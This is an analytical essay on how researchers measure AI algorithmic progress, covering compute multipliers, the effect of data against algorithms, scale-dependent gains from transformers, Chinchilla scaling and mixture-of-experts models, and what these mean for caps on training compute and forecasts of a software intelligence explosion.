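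| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–40× (95%, as listed by Epoch AI) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | GPQA Diamond score, after adjusting for chip prices | 3.2× (inference) | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

Several of these central estimates are close to three, but they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the estimates by Ho and by Gundlach alongside a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The implied halving times are 8, 7½ and 6 months, respectively. Ho estimated the fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, and Gundlach estimated the fall in the cost of running one at a given score. The two estimates could easily have been very different, and their closeness isn't much evidence that either is right.

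### Catching up and moving the frontier

Suppose a company trains the first model that can do some difficult task. Catch-up progress determines how soon someone else can train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. Frontier progress determines how much better the company's next model would be if its compute stayed the same. Comparing models at one level of ability measures catch-up progress, but forecasts of AI systems improving their successors mostly need the frontier rate.

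A follower has the advantage of knowing that the goal is possible, and it may know roughly how the leader got there. It can also train on the leader's outputs and aim at benchmarks on which the leader has already done well. As with DistilBERT, the follower's compute total leaves out the teacher's compute, and a developer at the frontier can't make the same savings.

Whether to include distilled models depends on the purpose of the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves them out of its main estimate, which makes sense for measuring progress at the frontier. A regulator who wants to know how long a compute threshold will keep a dangerous ability out of reach should include them, because developers behind the frontier will use distillation.

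Catch-up also seems to be faster for new abilities. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Perhaps the first model to reach a high score is usually expensive and inefficient, and developers have already made the easy savings by the time that score is common.

Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because measuring it requires the comparison that Hernandez and Brown found too expensive to run. Researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models instead, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does with the Llama families. The frontier rate could even exceed the catch-up rate, if old methods gain so little from extra compute that only an enormous run could match the new ones. So although the advantages of followers probably make catch-up estimates too high for the frontier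 in most cases, they aren't a safe upper limit on progress there.

### Richer laboratories may have better methods

Parker Whitfill objects that the scaling law with dates assumes methods depend only on the date, so every laboratory in a given year has equally good software. Some laboratories have much better methods and data than others, and if those laboratories also have more compute, the fit mixes the effect of better methods and data with the effect of more compute. Ho calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of one of his own papers.

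Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute alone raises a capability score by 10 points. In any given year, a laboratory with ten times the compute also has better methods, which add another 5 points. An analyst who compares laboratories will conclude that ten times the compute is worth 15 points. Now suppose that the best model improves by 20 points in a year while its compute grows tenfold. Compute added 10 points and software added 10, so the software multiplier is 10. The analyst instead attributes 15 points to compute and 5 to software, which at 15 points per tenfold increase gives a software multiplier of only about 2.2.

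The error can also go the other way. If each tenfold increase in compute came with methods worth 2 points less, because the biggest spenders were a bit careless, the analyst would find a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase, and the same year's software multiplier would seem to be about 32. A larger dataset would have the same bias. Estimating the slope within one family of models helps because the recipe stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and Whitfill and colleagues both do this, but they then have to assume that Llama's slope also holds for other developers' models.

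Writing for Epoch AI, Ho accepts the objection and says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. At that extreme, the compute needed for a given result would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. He still thinks software improves several-fold a year, because methods with different flaws all point to fast progress, as do the GPT-3 comparison, reports from AI companies about computer vision, and Amodei's guess.

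Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says the number might change from day to day. This is higher than most of the fitted estimates because it includes post-training, which those estimates capture poorly or not at all. He cites his earlier finding that the first reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on benchmarks such as GPQA. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a lower overall rate of about 4.5-fold, and somewhat under 3-fold for progress on loss alone. The argument for including post-training seems strong, but nobody outside the laboratories has good data on how much compute it uses.

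### Has the rate changed?

Ho's February figure is still the most recent overall rate in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the group's work on the subject up to September 2026. But a formula with one constant rate may no longer fit, because it averages over slow and fast periods and may not describe either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, including the time horizon. On those three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times faster than other models.

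Pre-training progress has sped up as well. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

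The loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so the rate of software progress cannot simply be multiplied by seven. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used the additional compute it had acquired in the meantime. If so, much of the sudden improvement consists of delayed gains. Mowshowitz also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Estimating a software multiplier would require knowing the training compute of each model.

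### How much of the progress is better data

An efficiency gain of ten-fold a year looks odd when one compares actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate efficiency would have risen about a million-fold between them. Ho points out that their designs are not very different. DeepSeek-V3 has a more elaborate structure, but it is hard to see how that could make it a million times more efficient.

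Better training data could explain part of the gap. Researchers usually call their estimates "algorithmic progress", but the methods above can't distinguish a better algorithm from better text. Ho and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that needing fewer tokens to reach the same loss could mean that the model learns more from each token or that the tokens are better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience in the field that improved data has mattered far more than most of the well-known changes to model design. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, and generate large amounts of it to teach models specific skills.

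Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would have been useless as a measure when the training text varied.

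At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12 times more compute, and better recipes to 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped about as much with old text as with new. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is lower than every central estimate in the table, perhaps because the experiment used tiny models and left out reinforcement learning and the companies' private methods.

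*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence from larger models trained by Nvidia, each with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. With the same budget, three collections of web text led to average scores of 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2 on ten tasks. The spread of about 7 points was larger than the gain from the change in model design that the paper is about.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design hardly matters. Much of it makes large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, a benefit that small experiments can't show. Careful text selection may also matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages and need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little.

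Other evidence points to algorithms. A commenter on *We run out of data in 2028-2031* notes that an early version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes a 6,930-fold gain to specific changes other than data. That leaves only a factor of about three to explain in the 22,000-fold total from Ho and colleagues. But most of the gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says this is true of many innovations. One of the changes is the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which dates from 2017. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment excludes that switch. Both results could be right for different periods and model sizes.

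Data counts towards a model's compute multiplier in any case, but the source of the gains affects how long they can continue. Filtering the same internet text can't keep producing gains forever. Synthetic text might get around that limit, but Patel and Han didn't test it, and analysts usually leave out the compute of the model that generates it. On the other hand, Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different text and keeping whatever works.

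## Multipliers that change with scale and with the baseline

A laboratory that tests a new method on small models wants to know how much the method will help a large one. If the compute multiplier is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to find out. But the multiplier changes with scale for some of the most important methods of the past decade, including the two that account for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can explain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

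### A function in place of a number

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier M with a function f(C), where C is the compute that the new method uses. (The November 2025 version of the paper lets C stand for the old method's compute, which changes the algebra slightly but not the idea.)

Scaling laws show when this function is constant. Suppose the removable part of the loss is a / C^p for the old method and a′ / C^q for the new one. The old method catches up when

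a / (f(C) × C)^p = a′ / C^q,

which gives

f(C) = (a / a′)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

If the exponents p and q are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same for every run. Otherwise the multiplier changes with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. If the new method has the larger exponent, the multiplier grows with compute. If it has the smaller exponent, the multiplier shrinks and eventually falls below 1, where the new method is worse than the old one.

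### What small experiments account for

Gundlach and colleagues first tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023 from the contributions of individual improvements. They ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

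Most of the gains in the November 2025 version are small. A newer activation function (the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a 1.17-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave a 1.87-fold gain. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, a newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights), also gave a 1.87-fold gain. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments made less than 5% difference.

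These gains also can't simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the newer components reverted at once. Multiplying the separate ablations predicts that the modern version should be 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7. The modern components probably work better together, so putting one old component into a modern model does more harm than it did in its original setting. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

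The measured gains, combined with published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (discussed below), came to about 60-fold at small scale. That left a gap of more than 350-fold.

### LSTMs against transformers

Comparing designs at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. A transformer instead lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

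Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at eight widths on ordinary web text. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 11.2 million. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at the lower loss of 4.4. But the modern and retro transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the changes made to transformers since 2017 look like constant multipliers.

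Those two gaps are enough to estimate the LSTM's exponent. If 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, going from 5.3 to 4.4 cuts the removable loss from 3.4 to 2.5. With the transformer's exponent of 0.094, that takes about 26 times as much compute. The LSTM needs about 109 times as much, because its compute disadvantage also grows from 6.28-fold to 26-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.066. This small difference in exponents makes the multiplier grow roughly 2.7-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

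The numbers have moved between versions of the paper:

| | November 2025 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over LSTMs at small scale | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Switch to transformers, extrapolated to 2017 scale | 91× | about 77× |
| Total gain at 2023 scale | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of the log gain from two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives their older total. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the current total. Better data could account for much of the difference.

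Because gains multiply, the 88% is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,270, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which relies partly on this paper, similarly describes progress in the core learning algorithm as the transformer plus maybe another 10-fold gain since 2018.

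The paper's "2023 scale" is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a point on a trend line through notable models. GPT-4, released that year, used roughly 1,500 times more compute. Extending the same curves to GPT-4 would give a total multiplier in the tens of thousands, so the paper's headline figure depends on which model represents the year.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, and it needed no new architecture. In 2020, Kaplan's group at OpenAI recommended that most of any extra compute go into a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann's group at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

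Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain instead of running an experiment. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct, worked out the loss that a developer would get by following Kaplan's advice, and then asked how little compute a Chinchilla-style run would need to match it. In the November 2025 version this gives

f(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512,

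where C is the compute of the Kaplan-style run. Putting in numbers gives:

| Compute of the Kaplan-style run (FLOP) | Multiplier from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes nearly agree. Kaplan's gives a model with about 270 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's gives one with about 230 million weights trained on 7 billion. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives 1.2 trillion weights and 140 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives about 41 billion weights and 4 trillion tokens.

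This improvement came from correcting a mistake that was invisible at the scale where Kaplan's group worked. The large multipliers at the bottom of the table also hold only if a developer would have kept following the 2020 advice through several more orders of magnitude, which seems unlikely because someone would have tried more data.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a company settles on one recipe, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer, and never improves it. Each year it trains a new model with 4.2 times more compute, the historical growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. They find that the multiplier relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. They also assume that a mixture-of-experts model is always twice as efficient as a dense transformer (the ordinary kind, which uses all its weights for every token), so relative to a dense transformer the multiplier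 doesn't rise at all. With an invented starting value of 100 for the LSTM comparison, the record looks like this:

| Year | Physical compute | Multiplier relative to LSTM | Multiplier relative to dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 74 | 433 | 2 |

Both columns are correct, and they describe the same models, with nothing new invented since year 0. An analyst using the LSTM baseline reports that effective compute grows 6.8-fold a year, of which 63% is "software progress", while one using the dense baseline reports 4.2-fold growth and no software progress.

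The disagreement matters when predicting what would happen without more hardware. If the company stops buying chips in year 3 and keeps its recipe, both multipliers stop growing. The first analyst, having seen three years of steady 63% growth, might well expect it to continue. Yearly rates estimated from historical models can mislead in the same way, because compute rose throughout the period they cover.

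Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which use the November 2025 figures, estimate the size of the effect. Between 2017 and 2025 the total multiplier at frontier scale is 21,400, which means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP the total is 155, a doubling every 13 months, and most of that comes from the single switch from LSTMs to transformers. (The paper itself mentions only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is hard to square with the 26-fold gap it had already found at a smaller scale.)

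The transformer's multiplier can even fall below 1 when the baseline is more recent. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM. In its experiments, xLSTM consistently reached a lower loss for a given amount of compute, partly because its way of combining tokens takes less compute and so leaves room for a larger model. The 63% is therefore specific to the comparison with one old design and doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general, though the LSTM of 2012 can still be the right baseline for a history that starts in 2012.

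### Mixture-of-experts models

The 0% in the second comparison depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts models have a constant twofold advantage. In these models, some layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of two from the literature and left its dependence on scale to future work.

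The compute multiplier for mixture-of-experts models probably isn't constant. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grew with compute across the range they tested, mostly between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their formula predicts a multiplier of around 7 at 10²² FLOP. They checked this by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion weights, 0.85 billion of them active per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion weights. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

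The check covers only one scale, so it supports the size of the gain but not its growth with compute. The fitted coefficients imply that each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by about a quarter. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the 0% annual gain relative to dense transformers would become roughly 15%, even without new ideas.

Other estimates vary widely. Forethought cites a 20-fold multiplier at only 10²⁰ FLOP. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 7 to 11, but the upper figure comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which were trained on different chips and differ in many other ways. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about Gundlach's paper, suggests why some studies find such small gains. A mixture-of-experts model needs more tokens per active weight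 than a dense one to make the best use of its compute, so giving both models the same ratio handicaps one of them. By the commenter's reading of a January 2025 paper, the multiplier is about 3 when one expert in 8 is active and about 6 when one in 32 is.

### Reinforcement learning and data filtering

Nobody has published a curve of this kind for reinforcement learning, although it may be the most important recent source of progress. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning are probably scale-dependent, because it can only reward successes that happen. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 tries, there is about a 1% chance of seeing any success to reward. If it succeeds on average once in 20 tries, the chance is over 99%. A better pre-trained model can therefore learn from problems that are too hard for a weaker one to learn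 from. Several studies also report that small models stop improving earlier. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is only suggestive.

The benefit of data filtering, by contrast, seems to shrink as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes until further training stopped helping. Small models did better on filtered text, but for models with 330 million weights or more, the raw text eventually beat every filtered version. Large models could even benefit from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

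This is probably because filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same reversal in models trained on images and captions. The strictest filter was best and the loosest was worst in short training runs, but the order reversed with 20 times more training.

Filtering training data still helps at today's scales. Mohri and colleagues predict, from experiments with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, that training on a raw 240-trillion-token archive would overtake training on one standard filtered version of it at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest run they cite. This prediction makes it risky to apply a data multiplier measured on small models to large ones. Patel and Han, for example, measured a 12-fold gain from better data in runs of only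 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Developers can also filter training data to make a model worse at a particular subject, such as a dangerous one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing text about a subject lowers the scaling exponent for that subject. The filtered model therefore falls further behind as it grows, measured by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A single training run can have a multiplier far below 1 in the filtered subject and close to 1 everywhere else.

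### How reliable are the extrapolations?

By the usual rule of 6 × N × D, the largest transformer in the LSTM comparison used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 total applies to runs some 65,000 times larger. Small errors in the exponents grow enormously over such a distance. Starting from a multiplier of 6.28 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and keeping the transformer's exponent at 0.094, the formula for f(C) gives:

| LSTM exponent | Multiplier at 10²² FLOP |
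|---|---|
| 0.060 | 58,000 |
| 0.066 | 5,900 |
| 0.070 | 1,600 |
| 0.075 | 370 |

The 63% figure is just as sensitive to small changes in its inputs. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, an LSTM exponent of 0.070 reproduces it, while 0.066 gives about 84%. The finding that the transformer pulls ahead of this LSTM as both grow is therefore much better supported than any of the totals. An earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found a steeper curve for transformers.

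The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer provides one partial check at an intermediate scale, because it reported training compute for several translation systems. Sanderson and colleagues use those figures to estimate a multiplier of 20 to 50 at roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolated multiplier of 77 is higher, but not drastically, considering that the older translation systems weren't all LSTMs and translation is a different task.

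The LSTM may also have needed better settings, which researchers across the field have spent years finding for transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's own curve, that improvement would otherwise take about eight times more compute. They kept the change, so it doesn't bias their result, but it shows how much a single setting can matter. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at four or more model sizes, extrapolated it to the rest, and used a one-layer LSTM throughout. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might find better scaling for LSTMs.

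A setting that is equally bad at every model size shifts the curve without changing its slope, but one that gets worse with size creates a false difference in slope. Research on optimizers suggests that this happens. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared newer optimizers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, so the gain appears to fade with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputes this, reporting that the gains persist if researchers adjust the learning rate and related settings correctly as the model grows, and that performance deteriorates quickly if they don't.

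Tests at only two model sizes provide even weaker evidence. Sanderson and colleagues trained models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They classify multi-query attention and sparse attention as compute-dependent. From the smaller model to the larger one, the multiplier for multi-query attention rose from 0.67 to 0.93, and the multiplier for sparse attention rose from 0.52 to 0.96. But the combined multiplier for the three methods they classify as compute-independent also changed, falling from 3.5 to 1.8. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Both attention methods ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so by the paper's definition their multipliers should have been at least 1.

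### When a saving becomes a new ability

At 10¹⁵ FLOP, switching from an LSTM to a transformer is only an efficiency gain. One modern chip can do that much arithmetic in about four seconds. With the current version's multiplier of 7.9, an LSTM would need about half a minute to get the same result, so anyone with enough compute for the transformer would also have enough for the LSTM.

The multiplier from the same switch is very different at GPT-4's scale of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the curves hold that far, which is a big assumption, an LSTM would need around 10³⁰ FLOP to match GPT-4. The 50,000 chips that could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months would take about 2,500 years to train that LSTM, so in practice LSTMs could not have reached GPT-4's performance.

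If an invention's multiplier grows with scale, the invention can be an efficiency gain for a student with one chip and a capability gain for a company with a data centre. A constant multiplier also lets the richest laboratory reach a loss that nobody could reach before, but the older method would have reached it later with a somewhat larger budget. With a growing multiplier, the older method falls further behind as scale increases, until no realistic budget can make up the difference.

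This also makes it hard to say how much of the progress is due to software. The extra compute would have improved models much less without the transformer, whose compute saving would have been sevenfold or eightfold if models had stayed tiny. Any division of the gain between algorithms and compute therefore depends on which of the two the analyst holds fixed first.

Laboratories choose methods using small experiments, so they can overlook a method whose multiplier rises steeply with scale. Such a method can look mediocre or even harmful in a small test. A company without much compute may never discover the method's value at larger scales, and if it does adopt the method, it gains less than a larger rival.

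### Caps on training compute

Some proposals to slow AI development would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a run at the limit would match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The draft therefore also calls for restrictions on research into algorithms, which its authors consider controversial and normally a bad idea.

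If much of the historical gain came from growing compute, a cap would remain more effective than the threefold figure suggests, and the case for policing research would be weaker. A cap would also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover, because nobody could run the large experiments that reveal their advantage.

Sanderson and colleagues stress the opposite risk, that methods that help at every scale would keep improving models under any hardware limit, so they want oversight of algorithms as well. Their own experiments suggest those methods are not very powerful, given the fall from 3.5 to 1.8. Better data is a stronger reason for concern. Patel and Han's small experiments imply a 1.9-fold yearly gain, most of it from data. If that rate also applied at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would weaken about 25-fold in five years. Better model recipes alone, at the rate Patel and Han measured, would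 weaken it only about threefold.

Such a cap would therefore still need revising, though less often than the draft assumes. The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning and distillation from stronger models, either of which could weaken a cap considerably.

This makes policies that let compute grow while holding back research on algorithms look worse. Forethought's example is *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed down. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, and researchers would almost certainly notice. A millionfold increase in compute would make other methods whose advantage grows quickly with scale just as easy to notice, including some that nobody has had the compute to test properly.

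## Abilities the older method cannot reach, and multipliers that differ by task

At GPT-4's scale, an LSTM would need an enormous amount of compute to match a transformer. That amount is finite because Gundlach and colleagues gave both designs the same floor, a loss of 1.9 that no amount of compute removes. With a shared floor, the old method can match any loss the new one reaches, given enough compute. If the old method has a higher floor, the new method can reach losses that the old one never will. At those losses, the compute multiplier is undefined or, loosely, infinite.

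### When the old curve levels off

Two invented methods show how this happens:

old method: L = 2.2 + x

new method: L = 1.9 + x

where x = 0.3 × (10²⁴ / C)^0.1.

Both methods' losses fall equally fast as compute C grows, but the old method's loss can never get below 2.2. The new method reaches a loss of 2.2 with 10²⁴ FLOP.

The multiplier can count either the extra compute the old method needs or the compute the new method saves, and Davidson and colleagues point out that the two counts disagree when the multiplier changes with scale. For the invented methods, they are:

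| Compute (FLOP) | Extra compute the old method needs to match the new | Compute the new method saves when matching the old |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 18× | 9× |
| 10²⁰ | 160× | 29× |
| 10²² | 21,000× | 130× |
| 10²³ | 7.4 million× | 350× |
| 10²⁴ | no amount is enough | 1,000× |

With the new method, a developer can match the old method's performance at 10²⁴ FLOP using a thousandth of the compute, which is an ordinary efficiency gain. But no amount of compute lets the old method match the new method's performance at 10²⁴ FLOP, so for a developer who wants that performance, the invention is a pure capability gain.

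A formula fitted to real data has a ceiling of this kind. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) models the accuracy of image-recognition networks as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with compute and the other with the number of training images. Extra compute can raise the first curve only to 1, so with a fixed set of images the second curve caps the accuracy. The paper's central estimates imply a cap of about 86% for the methods of 2012 with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, though the uncertainty in one coefficient alone gives a range of 77% to 91%. Google's ViT-H/14 later passed 88%, with far more images. If the central estimate is right, the methods of 2012 could not have matched it through extra compute alone, though they might have with enough extra images. So whether a multiplier exists can depend on whether "the old method" includes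 the old data.

### Tasks a bare model cannot attempt

Tools provide the clearest cases. The weights of a model trained last year don't contain this morning's train delays, however long the training lasted. Davidson and colleagues gave no multiplier for many of the AI agents they surveyed, because a bare language model can't do those agents' tasks at all. One agent combined copies of GPT-4 with web search, the ability to run code, and a liquid-handling robot, and it carried out chemical syntheses. More training compute would not give a bare model the robot it needs for this work.

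Giving the older model the same robot easily removes this kind of infinity, though, and the comparison makes sense again. Davidson and colleagues recommend roughly this when they suggest comparing one agent design with another, but they found little data for doing so.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'", including tools, the ability to handle images, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and long reasoning. Tools and images belong on the list. The other two are more doubtful, because a model without them can at least attempt the same written questions. If a small model with the extra training matches a larger model without it, the training has a multiplier. But in advanced mathematics, for example, it is unclear whether a model with only 2020-style training and prompting could match the newer models at any size,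 and nobody is going to pay for the test.

### A new paradigm measured in old units

A disagreement about a Forethought paper illustrates the case where the older method's curve keeps rising but the newer method's is far steeper. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate how far AI could improve through software alone once AI systems do all the research. They count a tenfold rise in effective compute as one year of progress at the recent pace. Thirty years of progress in one year would therefore require either a 10³⁰-fold rise in effective compute or, as they think more likely, a paradigm shift that brings massive progress "without significant increases in effective compute".

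One reader objected that a new paradigm cannot, by definition, raise capability without raising effective compute. Effective compute is the compute the old methods would need to reach the same capability, so it rises whenever capability does. If the old methods could never match the new paradigm, effective compute would be infinite, so the increase could not be called insignificant.

The reply was that the size of the gain depends on which paradigm is the baseline. In a new paradigm, each doubling of compute might improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so a gain of M within the new paradigm would be worth about M¹⁰ in old units. If researchers then made the new methods ten times more efficient, the gain would be 10 billion in old units. A thousandfold improvement would count as 10³⁰, the full thirty years.

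The objector is right about the definition, since a multiplier relative to the old methods exists as long as their curve keeps rising. But the old units are a poor guide to what can happen next. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times more efficient, after AI has taken over the research, before it hits fundamental limits. A gain of 10³⁰ in old units sounds as if it breaks those limits, while a gain of 1,000 in new units sounds quite modest. Anyone using such a limit has to say which method's compute it refers to. The paper doesn't model a shift of this kind and says that it therefore underestimates the chance of extreme outcomes. (It also leaves out the possibility that the current paradigm stalls, so it underestimates the chance of very slow progress too.)

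### One change, many multipliers

Even when every multiplier is finite, a single change can have a whole collection of them. Davidson and colleagues' survey of post-training techniques has some striking examples:

| Change | Where it helped most | Where it helped less |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | more than 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | more than 7× on question answering; no significant gain in translation |
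| RETRO, which looks up similar text while predicting | 43× on one collection of text | 8× to 17× on another; almost nothing on two more |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | more than 3,900× in human ratings | more than 130× on three language benchmarks; little or nothing on many others |
| Minerva, fine-tuned on scientific papers | about 1,700× on MATH, a set of competition problems | about 5× on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |

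Toolformer's tools included a translator, and it still didn't translate significantly better.

Minerva's two numbers both come from mathematics. Minerva was built from PaLM, and its version with 8 billion weights beat the 540-billion-weight PaLM on MATH. The larger model had taken about 67 times more compute to train, so the multiplier on MATH is at least 67. The 1,700 comes from extending a straight line beyond the models Google had trained. When Minerva also took a majority vote over many attempts, the same calculation gave 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates seem implausibly high and that the straight line is probably wrong.

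InstructGPT's multiplier of 3,900 is also questionable because it is the product of two separately measured gains and relies on human ratings, which the model was trained to improve.

The slope of the old curve explains a lot of this variation. A technique that adds 5 points has a multiplier of about 3 on a test where ten times more compute adds 10 points, but 100,000 on a test where that much compute adds only 1 point. On some tests, larger models do worse, so no multiplier can be defined for even a tiny improvement.

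Researchers also like to report the tests on which their technique does best. Companies can aim their training at popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this as a reason to be more sceptical about fast progress, but only slightly, because the models generalise to some extent.

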